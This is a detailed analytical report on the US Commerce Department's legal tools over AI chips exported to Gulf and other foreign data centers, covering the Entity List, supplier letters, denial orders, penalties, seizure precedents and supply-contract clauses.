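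Amending the list takes more steps than revoking a license, though perhaps not many more. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to seek public comment before changing a regulation. BIS made the July rule effective on July 10, four days before its official publication, and could probably remove a company from the list just as quickly.

§ 4821(c) requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and to explain the reasons. It sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no veto. BIS can revoke a license without notifying the committees. Letting G42's approval lapse requires no notice either, because the expiry date is already in the rule and no amendment is needed.

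BIS could also use an extension to get new commitments. The supplement does not specify what form the "subsequent notice" must take or what it may contain. For example, BIS might offer G42 another year if the company accepts reporting duties and a shutdown clause for all its chips, including those it received under the July rule. This would give BIS a clear agreement to enforce, whereas ending the approval would add no new duties for the chips already installed.

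### The dispute over the UAE rule

Critics argue that the United States gave up too much. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that the administration significantly relaxed controls and that it is unclear what the United States got in return. Senator Warren condemned the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about possible national security risks.

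Warren's criticism came alongside concern about MGX. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company with ties to President Trump's family. This connection raises the question of why BIS singled out MGX for favorable review, but it doesn't show that the investment caused the decision.

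In a December 2025 letter, before the July rule, Meeks and Warren had already objected to the approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia because of both countries' human rights records and close relations with China.

The argument that licensing gives BIS leverage is strongest for future supply. Under the November 2025 approval, G42 could receive up to 35,000 chips, and BIS could attach conditions or withhold the next license. The July rule removed the limit and the need to apply to BIS for more chips. A supplier could send G42 100,000 chips before the April 6 expiry date if it had them to sell. That date gives G42 a reason to hurry, because chips that arrive before it need no license and the rule places no special restriction on them afterward.

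BIS kept some leverage because it can amend the list, enforce Part 744 and decide whether to extend G42's approval. That leverage would be much weaker over a company that had already received all the chips it wanted.

The administration presents the rule as recognition of an ally. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support for Operation Epic Fury and its commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology. According to the rule, the UAE also has a developed export control system, and BIS has an export control officer in the country. These facts support the argument that BIS can supervise trusted buyers without approving every sale, though the presence of one officer is little indication of how often anyone inspects a data center.

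The administration also expects an economic return. Under the May 2025 cooperation framework, the UAE committed to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, and BIS says the UAE has reaffirmed that commitment. This at least partly answers the claim that the United States received nothing. But no company's approval under the rule depends on the investments. If the UAE did not make them, the approvals would end only if BIS decided to amend the list, and chips already delivered would stay where they were.

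Saving paperwork can't have been a major reason, since BIS estimates that the whole rule will reduce license applications by about 50 a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950.

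## What can the Commerce Department do to a foreign operator that refuses to comply?

The Commerce Department can cut off a foreign operator's future supply of chips, parts and software, usually by putting the operator on the Entity List. If the department can show that a violation has occurred or is likely, it can also seek a denial order, which restricts what the operator may do with its existing chips and bars others from servicing many of them. Neither measure lets American officials remove the servers without the host country's help.

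BIS's options depend on what the operator has refused to do. Ignoring a shutdown clause in a license is a violation and could justify a denial order. Continuing to run chips after an ordinary revocation probably isn't a violation, so BIS would have to rely on the Entity List or on letters to suppliers. All of these measures are separate from fines and prison terms.

| Measure | Who decides | What BIS needs | Speed and length | Effect on installed chips |
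|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Reasonable cause to believe the operator threatens US interests | A vote within 30 days; no end date | No ban on use; new supplies need a license |
| Letter to a supplier | Senior BIS officials | The same, for a letter about one named party | Immediate, even by phone | No ban on use; that supplier needs a license |
| Temporary denial order | The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement | An "imminent violation" | No hearing first; up to 180 days, renewable | Restricts use by the operator and service by anyone |
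| Longer denial order | BIS, after a case, settlement or conviction | A proven violation, a settlement or a conviction | Slow to obtain; can last years | The same as a temporary order |

### The Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the procedure in CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency may propose a company. The committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless every member agrees to wait, and a majority is enough to add the company. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher committees and then to the President. The procedure gives the company no hearing before the vote.

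The standard for adding a company to the Entity List is low. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The company need not have broken any rules. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which the agency updated in November 2025, the company's activities need not involve items subject to the EAR.

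Suppose BIS revokes the license for a Saudi data center because its owner has started joint research with a Chinese defense university. The research breaks no license condition and uses none of the chips. BIS could still propose the owner for the Entity List. If the owner's only offense were refusing to switch off its chips, BIS would have to explain how their continued use harms American interests. Such a refusal isn't among the examples in § 744.11, though they are only illustrative.

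A company can also qualify by obstructing an inspection, whether by refusing an end-use check, giving false information or stalling until the check is useless. Its government's conduct can qualify it too. If the host state persistently prevents BIS from checking compliance, BIS may treat the company as a significant risk even if the company would have allowed the inspection.

BIS cannot put a US person on the Entity List. If G42 became a US person to keep its license-free status after April 2027, BIS could no longer list it but could still seek a denial order.

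BIS can also list an address without naming a company, if it finds a high risk that goods sent there will be diverted. The listed restrictions then apply to every company using that address. Listing a data center that houses servers for a dozen tenants would restrict all of them, including any that had no part in diversion. BIS reserves this measure for limited circumstances, such as an address that several listed companies share.

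Once a company is on the Entity List, suppliers need a license for any covered transaction in which the company is the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user. License exceptions are almost never available, and BIS most often reviews applications under a presumption of denial. Each entry has its own scope, so BIS could restrict everything subject to the EAR or only advanced chips and servers.

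Listing also overrides favorable treatment elsewhere. For example, if BIS listed Core42 for advanced chips, suppliers would need licenses even if it remained an approved entity in Supplement No. 8.

None of this forbids the operator from running the chips it already has. BIS's *Can I purchase items from a company that is listed* describes listing as adding license requirements to shipments *to* the listed person. The operator's own listing therefore wouldn't require a license for it to sell its servers, though a sale within Saudi Arabia would still need one under the ordinary rules. Banks may also process its payments, provided they don't knowingly finance a violation. But BIS calls every dealing with a listed company a red flag, and many suppliers will probably avoid even lawful business with the operator.

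### Letters to suppliers

Under § 744.11(c), BIS can notify a single supplier, without publishing anything, that it needs a license to send specified items to a named party. Exporters call this notice an "is informed" letter. It can start as a phone call, but BIS must then confirm it in writing within two working days.

The standard in § 744.11(c)(3) for a letter about a particular operator is almost the same as the standard for the Entity List. BIS can also send a letter if a buyer seems to be acting as a front for a listed company. Only two senior officials in BIS's strategic trade office can give the notice or direct someone else to give it.

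The rules are less clear on whether the interagency committee must vote before BIS sends a letter. Under § 744.11, BIS acts in accordance with the committee's decisions, and the committee's procedure lets it choose a letter instead of a public listing. But § 744.11(c)(3) provides that the committee "may add" the named party to the list, which suggests that the letter can come before the vote.

A letter binds only the company that receives it. If BIS writes to one server maker about a German data center, a rival that received no letter could keep shipping, so BIS would have to write to each likely supplier or list the operator publicly. But a letter lets BIS act more precisely. For example, it could hold up the next 5,000 chips, leave maintenance alone, and tell the operator how to get the shipment released.

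A letter from BIS would add little in Saudi Arabia, where advanced chips already need a license, though BIS could use it to cover other equipment that normally needs none. In Germany or Japan, a letter could restore control over chips that a supplier could otherwise ship without a license. It would not affect the use of chips already installed in any of these countries.

### Temporary denial orders

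A temporary denial order applies to the operator's conduct, but BIS must connect it to a violation. Under eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, BIS asks the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement for an order that is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent violation". The Assistant Secretary can sign it without hearing from the operator.

A violation can be "imminent" because it is likely, even if it won't happen right away. BIS can show that future violations are likely by pointing to an earlier one that was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to recur, and not merely technical or negligent. Smuggling chips through a shell company would easily qualify, but filing one quarterly report late would not.

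An operator that openly ignored a shutdown clause would probably fit too, since each day it kept operating would violate the license. The case is much weaker against an operator not bound by such a clause. BIS could argue that the operator's refusal is a sign it will disregard other rules, but BIS would need facts to support that prediction.

A temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days. BIS can ask to renew it for up to another 180 days, or for up to a year if there is a pattern of repeated or continuing violations. The regulation sets no limit on the number of renewals. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

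BIS can use this procedure against operators in friendly countries too. In 2024, it did so against three companies and two individuals in the UAE, including Turboshaft FZE and Treetops Aviation.

An order denying export privileges also doesn't guarantee that the operator will comply. BIS issued one against the airline Azur Air in April 2022. In 2025, BIS renewed the order again, this time for an extended period, because it found a pattern of "repeated, ongoing and/or continuous apparent violations". The order did allow BIS to warn others not to deal with the airline, which is much of its purpose.

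### Longer denial orders

BIS can deny export privileges for longer after it proves charges in an administrative case. An administrative law judge conducts the hearing, if there is one. The operator can also accept a denial order as part of a settlement. After a criminal conviction under certain export and security laws, BIS can use a shorter process, in which the director of its enforcement office issues the order after consulting the director of the licensing office.

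A denial order states whether it also suspends or revokes licenses in which the denied person has an interest. It can also impose probation and suspend all or part of the denial. In a settlement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could suspend a five-year denial while the operator admits inspectors and excludes certain customers. The operator would then know the penalty for breaking the agreement.

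### Who may service the chips

Both temporary and longer orders normally use the terms in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 764*. These terms bar other people from supplying the denied person with items subject to the EAR and from servicing certain items that the denied person already owns, possesses or controls. CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement from late August 2026 has the same wording.

The main difference between a denial order and an Entity List designation is that a denial order can restrict servicing itself. If BIS adds an operator to the Entity List, a technician can still tighten a cable or test a server, as long as the job involves no shipment of parts, software or technology that needs a license. Under a denial order, the same visit could be a violation even if the technician brought nothing. "Servicing" means installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing. The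 definition doesn't mention electricity or an internet connection, so a utility that only supplies power is probably not servicing the chips.

A denial order also makes it harder for the operator to sell its chips. Unlike the Entity List, the order's standard terms forbid others to acquire from the operator any item that is subject to the EAR and came from the United States.

The basic ban on servicing applies to items "exported from the United States," which leaves a gap for AI chips. If a Taiwanese company builds a server and flies it directly to Abu Dhabi, the server is subject to the EAR because of American technology, but nobody has exported it from the United States. Read literally, the ban does not cover it.

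The terms narrow this gap by also forbidding service on an item "of whatever origin" if the work uses other goods, software or technology that are subject to the EAR and come from the United States. A technician who installs an American spare part, or firmware sent from California, would probably fall within the ban, while one who uses only Taiwanese parts and tools might not. BIS may also issue "non-standard" orders, so it could expressly cover foreign-made chips, which would be the safer way to stop all service at a Gulf data center.

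Under the order, the operator itself faces restrictions on "using" or "storing" a "transaction involving" goods exported from the United States, and on benefiting from such a transaction. BIS would very likely say that running chips exported from the United States violates the order. But because the verbs literally apply to the transaction, an operator could argue that it is using a machine and not taking part in any transaction. For chips that never passed through the United States, BIS would have to rely on the order's catch-all for "any other activity subject to" the EAR. It is an open question whether merely running a server is such an activity.

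### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

For now, listing an operator does not automatically restrict chip sales to its separate subsidiaries, parents or sister companies. A supplier must still check that the affiliate isn't a front and that the chips aren't really for the listed operator.

In 2025, BIS briefly extended Entity List restrictions to any company that listed companies owned by at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. This Affiliates Rule of September 30 added holdings together, so if one listed company owned 30 percent of a cloud provider and another owned 20 percent, the provider faced the restrictions.

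Six weeks later, BIS suspended the rule for one year (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). The suspension was part of a trade deal between the United States and China, and the restrictions would return automatically on November 10, 2026 unless BIS acted (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025).

BIS extended its suspension of the expansion of end-user controls to January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the continuing truce. Beijing also extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

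The 50 percent rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. The outcome seems to depend on talks with China, not on anything a Gulf operator does. The online text can be misleading because BIS's July 2026 copy of § 744.16 still includes wording from the Affiliates Rule and mentions BIS's stay only in a note at the end.

If the rule returns, listing a Gulf holding company would also restrict its majority-owned data centers. If only one data center company were listed, its parent and sister companies could still order chips, subject to the usual licenses and checks for front companies.

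### Threats against the host country

In the summary of its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS threatens foreign persons involved in evading the rule with Entity List designations and "temporary export prohibitions", which presumably means temporary denial orders. It also says that Commerce will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion". For those countries, it will consider:

- import restrictions
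- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status in the American export control system

These consequences are not automatic. New license requirements would be the easiest to impose, because the rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the group that now includes Malaysia and Brazil. The Secretary only has to consult the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Import restrictions would need a legal basis outside the EAR, which govern exports.

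If Commerce lowered the UAE's status, the country could lose the benefits it gained in July 2026, including License Exception STA. Emirati buyers with no connection to AI could lose out because their government had tolerated one data center's evasion. The Emirati government would then have a reason to pressure the operator, which American officials can't easily reach.

Even these measures wouldn't require anyone to turn off a chip. The threat also concerns evasion of the rule, so it is poorly suited to an operator that is lawfully running its chips after an ordinary revocation.

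### Why taking the chips needs the host state

An American court can order the forfeiture of property abroad, but someone with authority in that country has to hand the property over. This can take many steps even when the other government is willing, as it did with the return of a Boeing 747 from Argentina.

The Iranian airline Mahan Air had been under a temporary denial order since 2008. According to the Justice Department, it transferred an American-made plane to Emtrasur, a Venezuelan state-owned cargo airline, around October 2021 without permission. Emtrasur then flew the plane between Caracas, Tehran and Moscow. In June 2022 it landed in Buenos Aires, where Argentine authorities detained the crew and searched the plane.

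On July 19, 2022, a federal court in Washington issued a seizure warrant for Emtrasur's Boeing 747, which was in Argentina. The Justice Department sent the warrant to Argentina in August, and Commerce issued a denial order against Emtrasur the same day. The American court gave the United States full title to the plane on May 3, 2023, but Airport Technology's *Argentina surrenders Emtrasur 747 aircraft to the US* reports that an Argentine judge did not order its return until January 4, 2024. Argentina handed it over on February 11, after more than 18 months of work by both governments, according to the Justice Department's *Former Iranian-Owned Boeing Aircraft Successfully Returned to the United States*.

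The United States owned the plane for nine months before it took possession. If the property had been chips in a data center, the operator could have kept running them during that time unless local authorities intervened.

The case also depended on facts that a chip dispute may lack. Mahan Air broke its denial order, and Emtrasur then reexported the plane without permission. Prosecutors would have no comparable violation to cite if a server arrived under a valid license and stayed within its terms. The plane had also flown to a third country, so American officials did not have to ask Venezuela to surrender an aircraft belonging to its own state airline. Because servers stay where they are installed, the request would go to the operator's home government. For Humain, that means asking Saudi Arabia to take equipment from a company that its sovereign wealth fund owns.

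Other aircraft cases have the same limits. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Venezuelan Aircraft* reports that Dominican authorities seized a jet used by Venezuela's state oil company. American prosecutors said the jet's maintenance had illegally involved American parts, so improper servicing, like an improper sale, can support a seizure. The Justice Department's *United States Obtains Warrant for Seizure of Airplane* reports that an American court authorized the seizure of a Boeing 737 belonging to the Russian oil company Rosneft. That warrant does not empower American agents to take the plane inside Russia.

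### What a Gulf operator has to lose

The threat of losing future chips is strong while an operator is still building, but it weakens as more chips are installed. If a company has approval for 35,000 chips and has installed 10,000, listing the company would put the other 25,000 at risk. Once it has installed 30,000, only 5,000 of the approved chips remain at risk. It would still lose access to later generations, and its customers and lenders might leave.

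Humain and G42 have particular reasons to avoid a break with the Commerce Department, since Humain's plans exceed its known approval and G42's approval is due to expire. A private warning about the Entity List might be enough to make such companies comply.

The threat of listing gives an operator a reason to switch off the disputed chips, because doing so can protect its supply. Once BIS lists the operator, that supply is gone, and shutting down the chips it still has would help only if it trusted BIS to reverse the listing.

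Commerce can't easily promise to remove an operator from the Entity List in return for shutting down its chips. The interagency End-User Review Committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so the Defense Department or any other member can block the deal unless a higher committee or the President overrules it. The operator also stays on the list while its removal request is pending.

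A listed operator may have less reason to cooperate on other matters. If BIS cut off Humain's American supply, for example, the company would find it much harder to keep its promise not to buy from Huawei. The warning of "future export restrictions" for data centers that keep serving Chinese companies would also do little to deter an operator that could no longer get the chips.

BIS can preserve more of its leverage by acting in stages, so that at each stage the operator still has something to lose by refusing to comply. It could first send a letter holding up one shipment, then add the operator to the Entity List for advanced chips only, with case-by-case review of license applications. If the operator turned to smugglers, BIS could still issue a denial order.

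Penalizing the operator would also hurt the United States. Nvidia and the server makers would lose sales, and American companies that rent the operator's chips could lose planned capacity. An operator that knows this may doubt that BIS will act, particularly if its government is an ally whose help Washington needs on other matters.

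## What can it compel from American suppliers, owners and staff?

The Commerce Department can stop American companies and citizens from supplying anything more that needs a license, and they face fines or prosecution if they supply it anyway. It generally can't order them to switch off chips they lawfully delivered or lawfully own, unless they accepted that duty in a license or settlement.

American parties are still much easier to reach than a foreign operator. Their money, offices and records are in the United States, their executives live there, and most of them need BIS's permission for other sales. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, shows the difference. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company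 on its "no sell" list the next month. But BIS's agents inspected Megaspeed itself together with Singaporean law enforcement. The statement mentions no order to disable chips.

### What BIS can order and what it can only forbid

Most of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are prohibitions, which a company obeys by not doing something. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also require a few actions. Under its 2020 enforcement rule, it can require people in the United States and abroad to produce records the EAR require them to keep. It can also order carriers to return cargo and enforce any duties a license contains. The protective measures in § 764.6 of the EAR, as reproduced in the eCFR, do not include shutting down equipment.

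The difference between an order and a prohibition matters much more for a supplier than for an owner. If BIS forbids Nvidia to deal with a Saudi operator, the operator's chips keep running. An American company forbidden to operate its own cluster, however, has to switch it off. So for American owners, the important question is whether BIS can forbid operation at all.

Section 734.5, which lists the activities of US and foreign persons that are subject to the EAR, is of little help to BIS. It contains only two categories: US persons' activities connected with certain weapons and military-intelligence work, and activities "prohibited by any order issued under the EAR". BIS could cite the second category and issue an order against operating a named cluster. But the section describes the reach of BIS's orders and doesn't create a new kind. The established kind is the denial order, which normally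 requires a violation or a likely one.

### The company that sold the chips

A vendor must stop shipping under a revoked license. It must also check everything else it planned to send the same customer, since replacement processors, controlled technical data and new software keys may each need authorization. Any license conditions addressed to the vendor probably continue, and so does its duty to keep records.

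The vendor can otherwise keep dealing with the customer. It can answer questions using published manuals or send a technician who brings no controlled parts or technology, as long as it knows of no violation connected with the chips and the customer is not under a denial order. A cautious vendor may stop all support anyway.

Even if a vendor could disable the chips remotely, no provision on revocation would require it to do so. BIS could still ask, and a vendor with many other license applications pending would have a strong reason to agree. However, a vendor that agreed might breach its contract with the customer.

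### The American company that owns the data center

Suppose an American cloud company runs 20,000 chips in Saudi Arabia and BIS revokes the license under which they arrived. If the company keeps the same chips at the same site for the same customers, there is no new export, reexport or in-country transfer, so its legal position is close to that of a Saudi operator. American ownership doesn't change this, because ECRA's separate power over US persons' activities doesn't cover ordinary data center work. The company can therefore probably keep using the chips lawfully, though this too is an inference.

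If the license includes a shutdown clause, an American company that ignores it can't rely on a foreign government to protect its assets, because BIS can fine it in the United States. Prosecutors can also charge the executives who decided to ignore the clause.

American ownership also brings advantages that BIS could withdraw for future deliveries, including a place on the UAE's list of approved companies. Another is the exemption from the November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, which applies only if the shipper files reports. If a server maker never files them, its shipment to a cloud company's Malaysian site may have needed a license. General Prohibition Ten could then restrict the cloud company's use of those servers once the company knew of the violation. The cloud company should therefore ask its supplier for proof that the reports were filed.

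Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as part of the requirement for those five countries, not part of § 744.24. An American company in Malaysia can therefore receive 5,000 chips without a license but may still need one to give a Chinese AI developer computing power above the threshold.

Cloud companies often own foreign data centers through local subsidiaries. Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* defines US persons to include companies incorporated in the United States and their overseas branches. A separately incorporated Saudi subsidiary would fall outside that definition, but its American managers would still be US persons. The distinction matters for the limits on US persons' activities but makes little difference to the rules on chips, which bind American and foreign companies alike.

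### American staff and § 744.6

US citizens and permanent residents carry some export restrictions with them wherever they work. The main ones are in § 744.6. In the August 2026 text, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, a US person needs a license to "support":

- nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, in the countries specified for each
- whole plants for making certain chemical weapons ingredients
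- military-intelligence users or uses in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries
- certain work on advanced chip manufacturing in D:5 countries or Macau

The list does not include running an AI data center. The November rule amended Part 744, but BIS describes no new limit of this kind in its summary of the rule.

An American network engineer at a data center in Riyadh can generally keep working after an ordinary revocation. But if the engineer learns that a tenant is using the cluster to design missiles in Saudi Arabia, which is in Country Group D:4, the engineer would have to stop helping or get a license. Section 744.6 restricts "support" for such work, which includes any employment that the person knows may assist it. BIS denies license applications where the help would make a material contribution. The section wouldn't require the engineer to shut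 down the tenant's servers.

BIS can also tell US persons that an activity requires a license because it "could involve" support for one of the listed uses. It can do this through a general rule or by notice to one person, much like its letters to suppliers.

BIS used this power to limit chip manufacturing. It declared that whole categories of chipmaking work could involve support for weapons of mass destruction, without linking each factory to a weapons program. It could try the same with large AI clusters and require licenses for Americans who maintain them. The argument would be stronger for a cluster that serves Chinese military contractors than for one that serves Saudi hospitals. Even a successful rule would only remove American labor, so the operator could keep the chips running with other staff.

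The chipmaking limits exempt individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of the employer. If BIS copied that exemption into a new limit, the limit would cover Americans at a Saudi operator but not those at an Emirati one, because the UAE joined A:5 in July.

Staff face a more immediate problem if the chips arrived illegally. General Prohibition Ten applies to individuals as well as companies, so an American technician who knows that a server was smuggled risks a violation with each repair, even if their employer ordered it. The technician can decline the work or, like an operator, ask BIS for permission.

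### The maximum penalties

ECRA provides for criminal and civil penalties, and § 764.3 of the EAR sets out the administrative ones. BIS's *Penalties* gives the current figures:

- **Criminal:** up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both.
- **Civil:** up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

The civil penalty figure dates from January 2025 and still applies. Agencies normally raise it each year for inflation, but in April 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cancelled that year's adjustment. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that a lapse in government funding had left it without price data for October 2025. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* confirms that the cancellation covers export control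 penalties. The text of ECRA gives the amount before any adjustment, $300,000.

For a single unlicensed sale of chips worth $1 billion, the civil maximum is:

2 × $1,000,000,000 = $2,000,000,000

The fixed sum doesn't matter at this scale, because it exceeds twice the transaction's value only when the transaction is worth less than $187,237. Splitting the sale doesn't lower the vendor's maximum penalty, since ten shipments of $100 million carry a maximum of $200 million each, the same $2 billion in total.

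The total can go higher because BIS may impose a penalty for each violation. If the vendor also lied to BIS about the same sale, BIS could charge the lie separately and argue that it carries its own $2 billion maximum. Under BIS's settlement guidelines (CustomsMobile's copy), a company that doesn't settle early may face more charges and a larger penalty.

The maximum penalty is harder to calculate for something a vendor does after delivery. Suppose the vendor makes an unlawful $50,000 repair to a server from the $1 billion sale. If the repair is the transaction, twice its value is $100,000, so the maximum is $374,474. For two hundred such repairs, it would be about $74.9 million. If the vendor instead failed to file a required report on the chips, BIS might argue that the relevant transaction was the original sale. The vendor would answer that the sale was lawful and that the missing report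 was worth nothing by itself. The maximums under these two readings could differ by nearly $2 billion, and the penalty clause doesn't clearly settle which is correct.

Actual settlements usually start below the maximum. Since 2024, the guidelines have tied the starting amount to the transaction's value, whether the violation was egregious, and whether the company disclosed it voluntarily. BIS then adjusts the amount for matters such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance program. For the $1 billion sale, the starting amounts would be:

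| Type of case | With voluntary disclosure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $500 million | Up to $1 billion |
| Egregious | Up to $1 billion | Up to $2 billion |

Section 764.3 also allows BIS to deny a violator's export privileges. For up to two years, BIS can also require a violator to pay a fine before receiving certain privileges. BIS doubled that period in 2020. For a chip company, losing the right to export could cost more than the fine.

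### Honest mistakes, crimes and disclosure

Civil liability is generally strict. In CustomsMobile's copy of ECRA, the criminal clause covers a person who "willfully" commits a violation, while the civil clause requires only a violation, so a vendor can owe a civil penalty for a clerical mistake. But some rules, such as § 744.24 and General Prohibition Ten, make knowledge an element of the violation, and BIS must then prove it even in a civil case.

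This distinction matters when BIS revokes a license without notice. Suppose BIS revokes a license at nine in the morning, the vendor's warehouse ships at ten, and nobody at the company reads the message until noon. The vendor hasn't relied on the license after notice of its revocation, so it hasn't breached that part of General Prohibition Ten. But BIS could argue that the vendor exported without a license, a violation that doesn't require knowledge. The vendor could reply that a revocation takes effect only when BIS communicates it. Section 750.8 doesn't resolve the point, though a heavy penalty on these facts seems unlikely.

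Courts generally read "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, even without knowing which regulation it broke. That could include a salesperson who invents a buyer to hide a Chinese customer, or a manager who sends another shipment after reading the revocation notice. ECRA also covers anyone who conspires in the crime or aids it, so an employee who never handles the servers can still face prison.

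Voluntarily disclosing a violation lowers the likely civil penalty and may help a company avoid prosecution. *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) describes a possible safe harbor for companies that recognize their own violations. But after disclosing, a vendor may need BIS's permission to service chips that are already installed.

### What BIS and prosecutors have punished

The best-known penalties concern new shipments rather than the continued use of goods already delivered. In April 2023, the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without licenses. BIS had tightened its rules on supplying foreign-made goods to Huawei in August 2020, and Seagate kept selling for about a year. The penalty was about a seventh of the legal maximum. Seagate didn't have to recover the drives, and the case didn't cover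 drives Huawei had received before the rules changed.

Bosch made a similar mistake. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) reports that the German company supplied sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates between September 2020 and September 2024. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) puts the sales at $72 million. The $36 million penalty was half that amount, and at most a quarter of the maximum penalty. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* adds that Bosch cooperated and became the first company to avoid criminal prosecution under a new Justice Department policy. Although Bosch isn't American, its case shows what an American supplier could gain by cooperating.

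In July 2025 Cadence, an American company that makes chip design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Some employees had used another name for the customer. Here too, the case concerned what the company supplied after the restriction applied, not the university's use of older tools.

The AI chip cases have so far mainly involved smuggling. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on October 1, 2026, and prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China. The three-count indictment is not a conviction. In their November statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice counted seventeen defendants in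 six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

None of these cases punished someone merely for running, or letting a customer run, equipment that had arrived lawfully. This is better evidence of BIS's priorities than of the limits of its authority, because four cases are a small sample and companies may comply with private requests. Providing new supplies after delivery can lead to enforcement, as the seizure of the Venezuelan oil company's jet over its maintenance suggests.

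CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* found in September 2026 that penalties were rising while government training and outreach had slowed, and that pending legislation could raise fines further. A vendor with little recent guidance therefore has good reason to stop legally doubtful service work early, even if a court might eventually allow it.

### How supply contracts pass on the risk

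Revoking a license doesn't normally require the operator to shut down or return the chips, so the supplier's contract with the operator may matter more than the license. The two can agree to duties that BIS never imposed, and a court or arbitrator can enforce those duties as contract terms.

Suspension clauses usually let the supplier pause deliveries and support when export law prevents performance. The wording of the trigger is important. A clause that applies only when "continued performance would be unlawful" covers the next shipment after a revocation but may not cover a repair that needs no license. A supplier that stopped all support could then be in breach. It would be better protected by something like this invented clause:

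> If BIS suspends or revokes an export authorization for the equipment, the supplier may suspend deliveries and support, whether or not continued use of the equipment remains lawful.

The operator would want a limit on that right, such as continued security updates where the law allows them.

Termination clauses determine what happens if the suspension doesn't end. The main dispute is over money already paid. If an operator has ordered 10,000 chips and received 6,000, it will want its deposit on the other 4,000 back. But the supplier may already have paid a factory to make them, in which case it will want to keep part of the deposit. The contract can also allow the supplier to resell the undelivered chips, subject to export rules for the new buyer.

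A return clause goes further because the operator usually owns the delivered chips. Suppose the operator paid $240 million for the 6,000 chips ($40,000 each), and they are worth half that when BIS revokes the license. Requiring the supplier to buy them back at the original price would leave it with a $120 million loss, while a buyback at current value would leave that loss with the operator. The clause also has to cover shipping costs and any bank loan secured by the servers, because the bank may have to release them before they can be returned.

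Even a good return clause doesn't give BIS a right to the chips, because BIS isn't a party to the contract. The supplier could choose not to enforce the clause unless the license required enforcement. A supplier that leases the chips has a stronger claim, because it can demand its own property back, but it still needs the operator's cooperation or a local court's help to get into the building.

The operator has to pass the same risks on to its cloud customers. If it promised a Chinese developer 1,000 chips until 2029, it may need to end that service early to protect its own supply, and § 744.24 may not excuse the early termination if existing services can lawfully continue. Morrison Foerster advises data center operators to review their contracts promptly. Before the February 17, 2027 deadline, an operator should at least check whether its contracts allow it to suspend a customer because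 of a threat to future deliveries, or only when the service itself becomes illegal.

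## How long would the chips stay useful without American parts, software and service?

The chips would probably stay useful for several years. Published failure data suggest that a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, the processors that do the AI work, would still have roughly 7,500 to 9,500 working after three years without replacements. The operator would lose more from missing out on faster chips than from these failures. Revocation alone may not cut off most support, because the license exceptions for repairs and bug fixes don't require the original license to stay in force.

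### What a cluster needs after installation

Accelerators, memory, network cards, cables and storage drives all break. The operator needs drivers, which let the operating system use a chip, and firmware, the software built into each device. Some sites also rely on the vendor's engineers, subscription software or a management system run from abroad.

New hardware needs a lot of maintenance. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, reports that automated maintenance such as firmware upgrades interrupted training on a cluster of about 16,000 accelerators at least once a day. *TrainMover* (2024) lists urgent security patches and driver updates among the routine reasons for stopping a job.

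Two license exceptions cover most of these needs, RPL for replacement parts and TSU for operating software, repair information and bug fixes. The table assumes that the parts and software are subject to the EAR, that nobody has committed a violation connected with the chips, and that an Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR.

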